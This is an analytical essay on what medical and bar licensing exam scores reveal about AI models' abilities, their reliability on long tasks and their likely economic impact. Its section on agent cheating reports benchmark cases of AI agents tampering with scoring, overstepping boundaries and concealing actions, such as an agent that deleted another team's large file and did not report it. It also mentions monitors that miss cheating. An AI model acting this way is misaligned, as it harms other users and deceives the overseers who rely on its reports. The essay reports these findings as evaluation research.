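| Nursing | 220 | 90.9% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 98.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

For each question, the researchers compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of the 12 configurations that did. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the rankings of questions by these two shares had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation would be below 1 even if exactly the same questions were hard for people and models, because all 12 configurations correctly answered the same 81% of the questions, which therefore tie for easiest in the models' ranking.

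For comparison, the researchers simulated models that were better than the candidates on the same scale. A simulated model's odds of answering a question correctly were the candidates' odds times a multiplier, which was the same for every question. Suppose the multiplier is 20. If half of candidates answer a question correctly, their odds are 1 to 1, so the model's are 20 to 1, or about 95%. If a fifth of candidates answer correctly, their odds are 1 to 4, so the model's are 20 to 4, or about 83%. The researchers chose the multiplier so that the simulated average score matched the models' actual average, and ran the simulation 2,000 times.

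The simulated correlation averaged 0.63 and was above 0.40 in all 2,000 runs. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147.

The models' advantage over the candidates is therefore uneven, and on some questions that people find hard, it is larger than the overall scores would suggest. One plausible explanation is that many of these questions depend on obscure facts that a candidate may never have come across but that were probably in the models' training text. The study did not sort the questions in this way, so this is a guess. Training on similar questions could also produce the same pattern.

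The result rules out one account, in which models have the same advantage on every question, but a different single-scale account might still fit. The 12 configurations come from only four models and two companies, and each ran once. The researchers also had no answers from individual candidates, so they could not test measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues say is missing. The gap does not suggest that the models know less than the candidates. On every question that at least 80% of candidates answered correctly, at least half of the configurations did too.

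Other results from the same study suggest that models do not take exams very differently from people. When a model was wrong, it chose the candidates' most popular wrong option 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected if its errors had followed the same pattern as the candidates' errors. The models also did not seem to rely on crude tricks. Always choosing the longest option would score 34.6%, which is better than guessing but far below the models' scores.

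Cirkel and colleagues found a similar mismatch with more questions and newer models. They used 7,485 questions from German medical licensing exams held between 2019 and 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 13 models they tested, scored 99.3% on the exam that students take after their second year and 98.4% on the one after their fifth. On the questions without images, the correlation between how difficult questions were for students and for models was 0.32 for the earlier exam and 0.33 for the later one.

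In the later exam, 197 of these 3,244 questions were hard for students (at most 30% answered correctly) and 323 were hard for models (at least two of the top models got them wrong). Only 40 questions were in both groups. About 20 would be in both by chance (197 × 323 / 3,244), so the connection is weak. Students got 63% of the questions that were hard for models right, not far below their 75% on the whole set.

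Cirkel and colleagues asked five language models to describe what these questions had in common, without telling them how the questions had been selected. The descriptions broadly agreed that the questions hard only for models were about choosing the right next step in a realistic clinical situation. If the descriptions are right, the models' remaining errors are concentrated in the part of the exam closest to a doctor's work, as critics of the exams would expect. This evidence is tentative because it rests on language models' reading of a sample of questions.

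Questions with images show the unevenness more clearly. On the earlier exam, students' scores fell from 71% on questions without images to 64% on questions with them. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 83%, making more than 20 times as many errors. An examiner who saw only its total score of 97% would have no reason to suspect this gap, because no ordinary student has such a profile.

### Newly written exams

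The main reply to the critics is that models also score highly on exams they cannot have seen. In the Spanish exams of January 2026, the models' best score in medicine was 202 out of 203. OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models by the end of 2025, so the exact questions were almost certainly not in the training data, unless the examiners had reused old ones.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues, more cautiously, did not test for contamination and note that an exam's date doesn't rule out earlier exposure to related questions or recurring topics. But Mitchell calls this approximate retrieval, and it is quite different from memorizing the answers. A model that can answer nearly any new question on a medical syllabus by drawing on similar ones has at least a very good command of the syllabus.

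Other recent results support the same conclusion, but with less certainty. The German examiners restrict access to their questions, but earlier researchers obtained many of them through study platforms, so some may have been in the training data. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four 2025 models on Japan's national medical exam. Those scores combine the 2019 and 2025 exams, so they don't show how the models did on the newer questions alone.

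Memorizing questions would also tend to make models strong in subjects whose questions circulate online and weak in others. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) found little sign of this. Across 1,000 openly available models, ability on MMLU's science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest. The models ranged from tiny to very large, which raises the correlation, but MMLU still seems to measure something fairly consistent across subjects. Paquin and Jain think this is mainly the ability to retrieve facts, not reasoning.

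The new exams largely establish what Kane calls generalization. A high score on one medical exam is good evidence that a current model will do well on the next. The new exams are much weaker evidence for extrapolation beyond exams, because they have the same format and syllabus as the old ones and leave out the same things.

Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in their subtitle when they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". A model that passes a medical exam has a good deal of the knowledge doctors need, and failing shows that some of it is missing. Even if exams measure something else in models, people can still use the scores to choose between models, as long as those with higher scores also do better work.

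The objection is strongest against comparisons between a model and a person. Whether or not a licensing exam predicts how well people will practise, a candidate who scores 95% almost certainly can read the images and knows the things that examiners take for granted. A model with the same score may lack some of these abilities and exceed every human candidate in others, so a pass mark based on human standards doesn't carry over to it.

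## The view that impact depends on what no exam tests

On the third view of exam scores, even an accurate score forecasts AI's impact badly, because that impact depends on factors no exam measures. Even if a bar exam measured legal skill as accurately in models as in people, a model's score wouldn't show how soon law firms would adopt the model, what they would let it do unsupervised or how many copies they would run.

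People who hold this view disagree about whether forecasts based on exam scores are too high or too low. Some expect impact to lag well behind scores, because models are unreliable and organisations change slowly. Others expect impact to exceed what scores suggest, because a model that passes an exam is also cheap, fast and easy to copy.

### Slow change in organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's economic impact will lag behind advances in its methods, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They class AI as a "normal" technology alongside electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy as those did, but over decades. Researchers first invent methods, such as language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them.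 Different things limit the speed of each stage, and an exam score measures progress only in the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example of the later stages in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. This supports the distinction between a capability and its use, but it also shows that a product change can remove some barriers almost immediately.

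Other barriers last much longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, which all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. More doctors probably do so now, but they remain liable for the result.

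Liability also limits how much time a model can save. Imagine a lawyer who spends ten hours on a contract, three of them drafting and the rest advising the client and negotiating. A model that drafts instantly saves at most three hours. If the lawyer, who has to answer for the contract, spends two hours checking the model's draft, the saving falls to one hour. A model with a better exam score might need less checking, but the lawyer would still spend seven hours advising and negotiating. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that AI speeds up a part of the work that was not holding up the rest.

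Epoch AI's *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* (2025) attributes part of the gap to the tests themselves. In its account, language model researchers in 2016 hardly thought of the models as able to do economically useful work. They underestimated how fast the models would improve, and may have deliberately built simple tests as substitutes for real tasks. If that is the main reason, more realistic tests should forecast economic impact much better. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, high scores on even a perfect test of legal work would come years before any change in law firms.

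### What 95% reliability amounts to

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, includes reliability among the speed limits. A candidate who gets 95% on an exam has done very well, because each question counts separately and a wrong answer costs one mark. In a job made up of steps that all have to be right, a single mistake can spoil the whole. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability

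P = pⁿ

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete a 20-step job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Scores on a saturated exam give very little indication of which leading models are close to that level.

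Without the independence assumption, a 95% success rate on each of the 20 steps is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0% to 95% for the whole job. If all the failures occur in the same 5% of jobs, perhaps because the agent misunderstood the instructions, the other 95% have no failed steps. If every job has exactly one failed step, no job is completed without a failure.

The formula also treats every error as final, but agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can try again when its program returns an error message. If an agent fixes half of its errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it fixes four in five, the chance is 82%. But steps late in a long job may be harder than the same steps tested alone, because the agent has more to keep track of. The 36% is best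 read as an illustration of the risk from unnoticed errors in long jobs, not as an estimate for any particular agent.

Agents have become better at long jobs. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They and three colleagues found much to doubt, but accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Google's system could shut down and restart any agent that stalled, so it did not depend on every agent succeeding.

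Average accuracy also doesn't show how predictable a model's failures are. One model might always fail on the same tenth of tasks, while another fails on a different tenth each time. Both get the same score, but an employer can avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, and has to check everything the second one does. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

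### How often agents cheat

Employers also need to know whether an agent will do the job honestly when a shortcut is available. Licensing bodies look into this for people through character inquiries that are separate from the exam, but a model that passes the exam has not undergone any such inquiry.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte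 file that another team was using and did not report it. The agent would have received full marks on a test that checked only for free space.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The top four models in the table have reports dated within one week of November 2026, yet their rates differ by a factor of more than 20. Nobody could have guessed these differences from exam results. They matter commercially because a firm would have to supervise an agent that cheats in a fifth of such situations far more closely than one that almost never cheats.

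These percentages don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use, where tempting shortcuts may be rarer than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Cheating is also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The results also may not carry over to more important work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that they do when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, as is predicting performance in legal practice from a bar exam score.

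### Cheap, fast and easy to copy

One argument for expecting AI to have more impact than exam scores suggest is that an exam tests one candidate at a time, while a model can be copied. A person who passes the bar exam adds one lawyer to the profession, who can work perhaps 50 hours a week. Once a model reaches the same standard, its developer can run as many copies as its computers allow, day and night, and give every customer access the same day. The model therefore adds far more capacity for work, even if its score is identical to the person's.

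In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that people pay too much attention to how clever a single model is. A company could copy an AI manager along with everything it has learned about the business, which it cannot do with its best human manager.

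Google's operating system is a small example of what cheap copies might do. A few dozen agents with specialized roles worked on it together. Google put the cost at $916.92 for 2.6 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), or about 35 cents per million. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues credited Google with publishing the cost, but noted that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines. Simple operating systems are also a common student project, so the agents may have copied or recalled existing code, and Google released neither the code nor the logs needed to check. The price is still impressive, but it leaves out whatever the staff spent on writing the prompt and on earlier attempts.

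Low cost can also make up for low reliability. The agent that finishes a 20-step job 36% of the time has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.64¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a professional charges $5,000 for the job, an attempt by the agent costs $10, and checking an attempt costs $200. An employer who keeps trying until an attempt passes the check will spend just under $600 on average. If checking costs $3,000, the average is about $8,400, and hiring the professional is cheaper.

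Running many cheap copies of a model helps most where the work is easy to check, as in programming, where automated tests catch many faults. It helps much less with legal advice or a diagnosis, which may take an expert nearly as long to check as to produce. Copies of one model also tend to have the same weaknesses, so ten attempts may all contain the same mistake. Copying doesn't improve a model's conduct either. A model that cheated in 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

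An exam might also understate what a model can do because candidates usually sit exams without a library or a search engine, whereas an agent at work can search case law, run calculations and test its own code. Professionals use such tools too, so tools give a model less of an advantage over people than speed and copying do.

### Whether better agents would remove the barriers

Both sides accept that there are barriers between a high score and a large impact, but they disagree about whether improvements in AI can remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement" because the barriers lie in laws, habits and organisations, which a better model does not change.

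In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replies that the whole debate depends on whether AI will cover "the full range of human capacity", including the management of other AIs. If AI adoption is slow because people must redesign workflows and learn new skills, an AI that could do those things would speed up its own adoption. If AI still can't do some task, theahura suggests, developers could pay people to be recorded doing it, then train the next model on the recordings.

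The barriers seem too varied for either side to be right about all of them. The range of cheating rates among models released in the same month suggests that developers can close at least part of the reliability gap. Legal liability would remain even if models made no mistakes, although a firm would accept it more readily for a model that rarely made any. The slow retraining of staff matters less to a new company built around agents, but such a company still could not replace the equipment in a control tower or sign a court filing without a licensed lawyer.

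A lag might also be constant. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that real workplaces impose a "messiness tax" on models, which may multiply the length of task they can handle by a fixed fraction. Suppose the fraction is a quarter, and the length of task that models can do in tests doubles every six months. Workplace performance would then trail test performance by a constant two doublings, or one year, so the tax would delay the impact of AI without slowing it down.

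In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". In July 2026, Narayanan predicted in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that jobs would change radically but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview that month, quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he expected AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, leaving people the tasks that nobody has yet defined. Exams consist almost entirely of precisely specified tasks, so on this account a model could pass all of them and still leave people plenty to do.

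People who expect better agents to remove the obstacles predict much faster change. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), another of Anthropic's founders, foresees "change of a magnitude that I believe none of us have yet experienced" from technology that could arrive within two years, though he does not argue from cost or copying. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* takes an intermediate position. In it, a researcher estimated when AI would do particular parts of the job well enough to use, with even odds by mid-2028 in one case, but did not conclude that AI would take the whole job by early 2029.

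The economy has so far looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they report that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, citing average growth, US unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Vinsel likewise finds that people are adopting the technology in an entirely ordinary way. But *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Adoption would also start slowly if agents had only recently become reliable enough to use. A stronger test will come when agents are dependable and firms still have to decide what to do with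 them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such agents would strain their argument much more.

They have also become more cautious in their claims about AI that improves its own design. After the release of GPT-5, Narayanan said that even such AI would follow the usual patterns, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. By July 2026, he was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs.

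Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for a lag is not meant to cover deliberate harm because, as they point out, an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Someone who uses AI to find security flaws needs no licence, retrained staff or insurer. A biological attack still faces practical obstacles, but they do not depend on how quickly hospitals or law firms change how they work. Thompson is therefore consistent in accepting the slow timetable for jobs but rejecting it for dangers.

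## What licensing exams predict in people, and whether it carries over

Taking a model's bar exam score as a sign of legal ability assumes that the exam predicts good legal work in people. Researchers have rarely checked this for lawyers. They know more about doctors, because hospitals record patient deaths.

### Bar scores and ratings of new lawyers

The main study of lawyers began with a disagreement between David Faigman, dean of UC Law San Francisco, and Rick Trachok, chair of Nevada's Board of Bar Examiners. According to the law school, Faigman thought that multiple-choice questions could not measure a lawyer's competence, and Trachok defended the exam. Neither had data, so they set up the study together.

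For *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues (2024) contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had joined the Nevada bar after taking its exam between 2014 and February 2020, and 524 took part. Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and a judge. These people rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, such as spotting the relevant facts and writing persuasively. The scale gave examples of behaviour for each rating. The lawyers also rated themselves on five of the skills. Nevada used the same multiple-choice section and practical tasks as the Uniform Bar Exam, but wrote its own essay questions.

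The researchers then compared the ratings with each lawyer's first-attempt exam score, measuring score differences in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation above average typically beats about 84% of the group. The table shows how much higher ratings were for each extra standard deviation on the exam, as a percentage of the maximum rating of 5, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and time since the exam. The last column is unadjusted and shows the square root of the largest share of variation in ratings that each score explained.

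| Part of the exam | Self | Peers | Supervisors | Judges | Highest correlation with any group's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam | 1% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0.35 |
| Multiple choice | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0.32 |
| Nevada essays | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Ethics essay alone | 0% | −1% | 1% | 2% | 0.26 |
| Practical tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.17 |

Only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant. The practical tasks, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work, predicted ratings no better than the multiple-choice questions did. Faigman and Trachok, in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), called the relationship between multiple-choice scores and ratings "negligible, although positive", but saw a modest correlation between judges' ratings and scores on the written parts.

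"Negligible" is a little harsh. Nearly all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, so the judges' 4%, or 0.2 points, is a tenth of the range people used. With a correlation of 0.35, a lawyer in the top half on the exam has about a 61% chance of being in the top half on ratings, compared with 50% if the exam predicted nothing. That could help a firm that hires hundreds of lawyers, but it is very little help in judging any one of them.

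Several features of the study probably lowered the correlations. Lawyers chose their own raters and presumably avoided people who thought badly of them. Supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer, and no test can closely predict inconsistent ratings. The study also left out people who never pass the exam, because they never practise and have no work to rate. But this range restriction alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship. If the correlation among all candidates were 0.5 and the bottom fifth never practised, the correlation among the rest would still be about 0.40.

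The researchers used first-attempt scores, so they could include 84 lawyers who had failed at first and passed later. About half of these lawyers received average ratings or better. Supervisors rated lawyers who had passed the first time about 0.25 points higher on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The 84 may also have learned what they were missing between failing and passing.

Scott and colleagues also describe a much smaller experiment from 2021, in which 16 practising attorneys, all recognised as "super lawyers", took a mock version of the multiple-choice section. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. The attorneys had no reason to try hard or revise, but the result suggests that successful lawyers can forget much of what the exam tests, perhaps because they can look it up.

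Studies of professional discipline support the exam more. Robert Anderson and Derek Muller found in a 2019 paper (abstract on the blog Excess of Democracy) that California lawyers with lower bar scores were more likely to face discipline and disbarment. A study of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers found that those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Scott and colleagues object that discipline is a crude measure of competence. Only about one US lawyer in 400 faced it in 2019, some for faults that the exam doesn't test, such as failing to keep clients informed. The two sets of findings are compatible if the exam is better at identifying a few risky lawyers than at ranking all the others.

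### The examiners' reply

Long before the Nevada study appeared, bar examiners had said that they never meant the exam to forecast success. Kane (2009), the test theorist who distinguished generalization from extrapolation, set out this position when he left his job as research director at NCBE. A licence certifies that a new lawyer meets a minimum standard. Lawyers need the tested knowledge, since one who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them effective. Candidates with higher scores therefore won't necessarily do better work than those with lower ones.

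Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, gave practical reasons in The Bar Examiner for not trying to predict success. It is hard to find a definition of success that suits every kind of practice, or raters who are equally strict. Nobody can observe how people who failed the exam would have practised. Lawyers with all the required knowledge may still do badly because they are disorganized, miss deadlines, abuse alcohol or lie.

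Examiners instead judge the exam mainly by its content. Zhang and Chen (2022), also of NCBE, explain that NCBE surveys what new lawyers do and need to know, then checks that the questions cover it. The multiple-choice section has a reliability above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a candidate would get a similar score on another version. In *Testing Basics*, Joanne Kane and Andrew Mroch of NCBE accept that passing does not guarantee that a lawyer will be competent in all situations.

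This is a fair answer to the complaint that high scorers do not become much better lawyers. But it still depends on the prediction that people below the pass mark would serve clients badly. The Nevada study is only weak evidence against that prediction, because everyone in it eventually passed. States that give the same exam also set different pass marks. Trachok was persuaded enough to give up the national multiple-choice section. From February 2027, Nevada will instead require a test of basic law, a performance test of its own and 60 hours of supervised practice.

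If the examiners are right, a fail is stronger evidence about fitness to practise than a pass, and GPT-4's 298 was hardly better evidence of fitness than a bare pass. Its percentile was irrelevant to that question.

### Doctors' scores and their patients' survival

USMLE's *New Study* (2023) reports that patients of doctors with higher licensing scores were less likely to die in hospital and had shorter stays. It covered 196,881 hospital stays in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and chronic lung disease. For each extra standard deviation in a doctor's average score, a patient's odds of dying in hospital were 5.51% lower.

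Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the data with a method that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. They estimated a 6% reduction in the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this means about one fewer death per 650 patients. The reanalysis checks the statistics but is not an independent replication, because it uses the same hospital records.

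The reanalysis also allows a rough comparison with the Nevada study. Patients' death rates varied widely between doctors, even after adjusting for the patients' age and illness. The standard deviation between doctors was about 0.45 in the log-odds of death, and each extra standard deviation on the exam was associated with log-odds about 0.06 lower. Dividing 0.06 by 0.45 gives a correlation of about 0.13 between exam scores and patient survival. The true correlation may be higher, since some of the variation between doctors probably comes from differences in their patients that the researchers could not measure. Still, medical exam scores do not appear to explain more of the differences between doctors than bar exam scores explain between lawyers. The medical evidence is stronger because deaths matter more than ratings and don't depend on a rater's opinion.

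The blog post The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* makes a long list of objections to the original study:

- The researchers belonged to the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, and candidates' fees paid for the work.
- Outsiders cannot repeat the study because they lack access to the scores.
- The analysis left out transferred patients and, oddly for a study of hospital deaths, doctors who described themselves as hospitalists, meaning specialists in hospital care.
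- It credited each outcome to one doctor, although a patient in hospital depends on emergency staff, radiologists and many others.
- Residency programmes choose trainees partly by their USMLE scores, so high scorers may do better because they trained at better hospitals.

The last two objections are the most serious. The one about teamwork may mean that the study understates the link, because crediting one doctor with a whole team's results tends to blur real differences between doctors. The one about training suggests that the study may overstate the importance of the tested knowledge. If good scores get doctors better training, and that training saves patients, scores would predict survival even if the tested knowledge made no difference. A patient choosing a doctor would have little reason to care about this, but it matters a great deal for AI because a model doesn't get to train at a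 better hospital by scoring well on an exam.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems. It covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, the group that the Pennsylvania study left out, and 455,120 hospital stays by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The exam was the one internists take after residency to become board-certified. The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital, so high scorers could not look better just because they worked at better hospitals.

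Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital in that time. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, the difference in deaths was about one per 360 patients. The 30-day death rate was 3.5% lower in relative terms, on a base of 8.8%. The absolute difference was therefore about 0.3 percentage points at both seven and 30 days, which suggests that high-scoring doctors did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. Exam scores did not predict how long patients stayed in hospital or whether they returned within 30 days.

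Average scores in the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so an 8% difference is roughly 3% per standard deviation, about half the Pennsylvania figure. Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which sets the exam, according to the board's press release, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The comparison within hospitals also can't rule out that high scorers had better training before they arrived. Experiments can't settle such questions because researchers can't randomly assign exam scores to doctors.

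### When supervisors' ratings and outcomes disagree

Gray and colleagues also found that supervisors' ratings of doctors at the end of residency, which cover professionalism and patient care as well as knowledge, did not predict any of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. The study therefore can't rule out a small benefit from having a highly rated doctor.

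This finding weakens the case against the bar exam, because the Nevada study relied on the same sort of ratings. In family medicine, a study summarized in *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that USMLE scores predicted later exam scores but not supervisors' ratings. Judged by those ratings alone, medical exams would seem to predict little about a doctor's work, which is what Scott and colleagues concluded about the bar exam. Bar scores may likewise predict differences in clients' outcomes that supervisors don't notice. Lawyers have no measure like patients' death rates that would settle this, since a good lawyer may lose many cases by taking difficult ones.

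Licensing exams predict how well people do their jobs, but only weakly. The link with patient deaths is small but fairly well supported. The link with lawyers' performance is uncertain, and may be small or moderate.

### Traits that come with a person's score

Even if these exams predicted people's work very well, they might not predict a model's. A bar exam score predicts a person's work partly because it measures legal knowledge and partly because people with that knowledge tend to have other traits that the exam doesn't test. The diligence that gets a candidate through months of revision also helps a lawyer file court papers on time. Candidates can remember what a client told them last week. They have usually spent years at law school, where they had to meet deadlines and deal with other people, and examiners have looked into their character.

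A model may have acquired the knowledge without the rest. The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose that job performance depends half on exam skill and half on all other traits:

job performance = 0.5 × exam skill + 0.5 × other traits

Suppose job performance is 0.5 × exam score + 0.5 × other traits, where both are measured in standard deviations from the human average and have a correlation of 0.4 among people. A person who scores two standard deviations above average on the exam is expected to be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 above average on the other traits, so their expected job performance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. If a model has the same exam score but its other traits are two standard deviations below the human average, its job performance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, the same as an average person's.

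The model would match the person only if its other traits were also at 0.8. If they were at 2, perhaps because it was tireless and exceptionally well organized, it would reach 2 and easily beat the person. The human relationship between scores and work is therefore no guide to which models are better and which are worse, but the argument does not show that models are worse than their scores suggest.

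The example's numbers imply a correlation of 0.84 between exam scores and job performance, far above anything in the Nevada study. If exam skill counted for only a fifth of job performance, the person's expected performance would be 1.04, with 0.64 of that coming from the other traits, and the model's would be −1.2. When a job depends less on what the exam tests, a larger share of the score's predictive value for people comes from traits that a model may lack.

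For exam scores to predict the same things in models as in people, models' other traits would have to improve along with exam skill. This could happen if the same training improves both, or if developers work on both at once. The general factor across models is some evidence that their abilities rise together, though mostly on tests that are easy to grade. Conduct may be less closely tied to those abilities, since cheating rates differ so much among models released in the same month.

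The traits would also have to reach the level found in people with the same score, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose models' other traits rise with exam skill at the human rate of 0.4, but are always 2.8 lower than those of a person with the same score. A model at 2 on the exam then has other traits at −2 and job performance of 0, as before. A model at 3 has other traits at −1.6 and job performance of 0.7. The model with the higher exam score would always perform better on the job, and each extra point would raise job performance by as much as it does in people. Yet every model's job performance would be 1.4 below that of a person with the same score.

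Even a relationship like this might not hold if developers trained models specifically for the exam. In the example, a developer who raised a model's exam skill from 2 to 3 without improving anything else would raise its job performance by 0.5 instead of 0.7. People who cram also improve their exam skill without improving much else, though on a smaller scale, and they still have to complete a degree and, in medicine, a residency. A similar process for a model would involve separate tests of its honesty, memory and handling of clients, then a period of supervised work before anyone relied on it without supervision.

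## From the bar exam to legal work

GPT-4 took the bar exam in early 2023, and there is now enough evidence to compare its result with how language models perform in legal work. The figure most people remember, the 90th percentile, depends on an odd choice of comparison group.

### How a score of 297 became the 90th percentile

NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam, but until 2019 Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers who tested GPT-4 reported its score as 297 and used the Illinois chart for February 2019 to place it at about the 90th percentile. They mentioned this only in a footnote to a draft paper. OpenAI displayed the percentile prominently on its website and in its technical report, without giving a source.

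Because most February candidates are retaking the exam, Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, worked out where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
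| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure for the whole exam comes from another Illinois chart. No chart existed for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and NCBE scales the written half to match, so the average total is 287.6. Martínez estimated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

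σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark and μ the average. The share of candidates who fail determines z, the number of standard deviations between the pass mark and the average. Suppose the pass mark is 20 points below average and 27% of candidates fail. On a bell curve, 27% of values lie more than 0.6 standard deviations below the average, so z is −0.6 and σ is −20 / −0.6, or about 33 points. GPT-4's score (298 in OpenAI's version) would then be about 0.3 standard deviations above average, higher than 62% of first-time candidates.

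The last row leaves out everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Suppose 31 of every 100 first-time candidates fall below it. The 62 candidates GPT-4 beats then include those 31 and another 31 of the 69 who pass, so GPT-4 beats 45% of those who pass.

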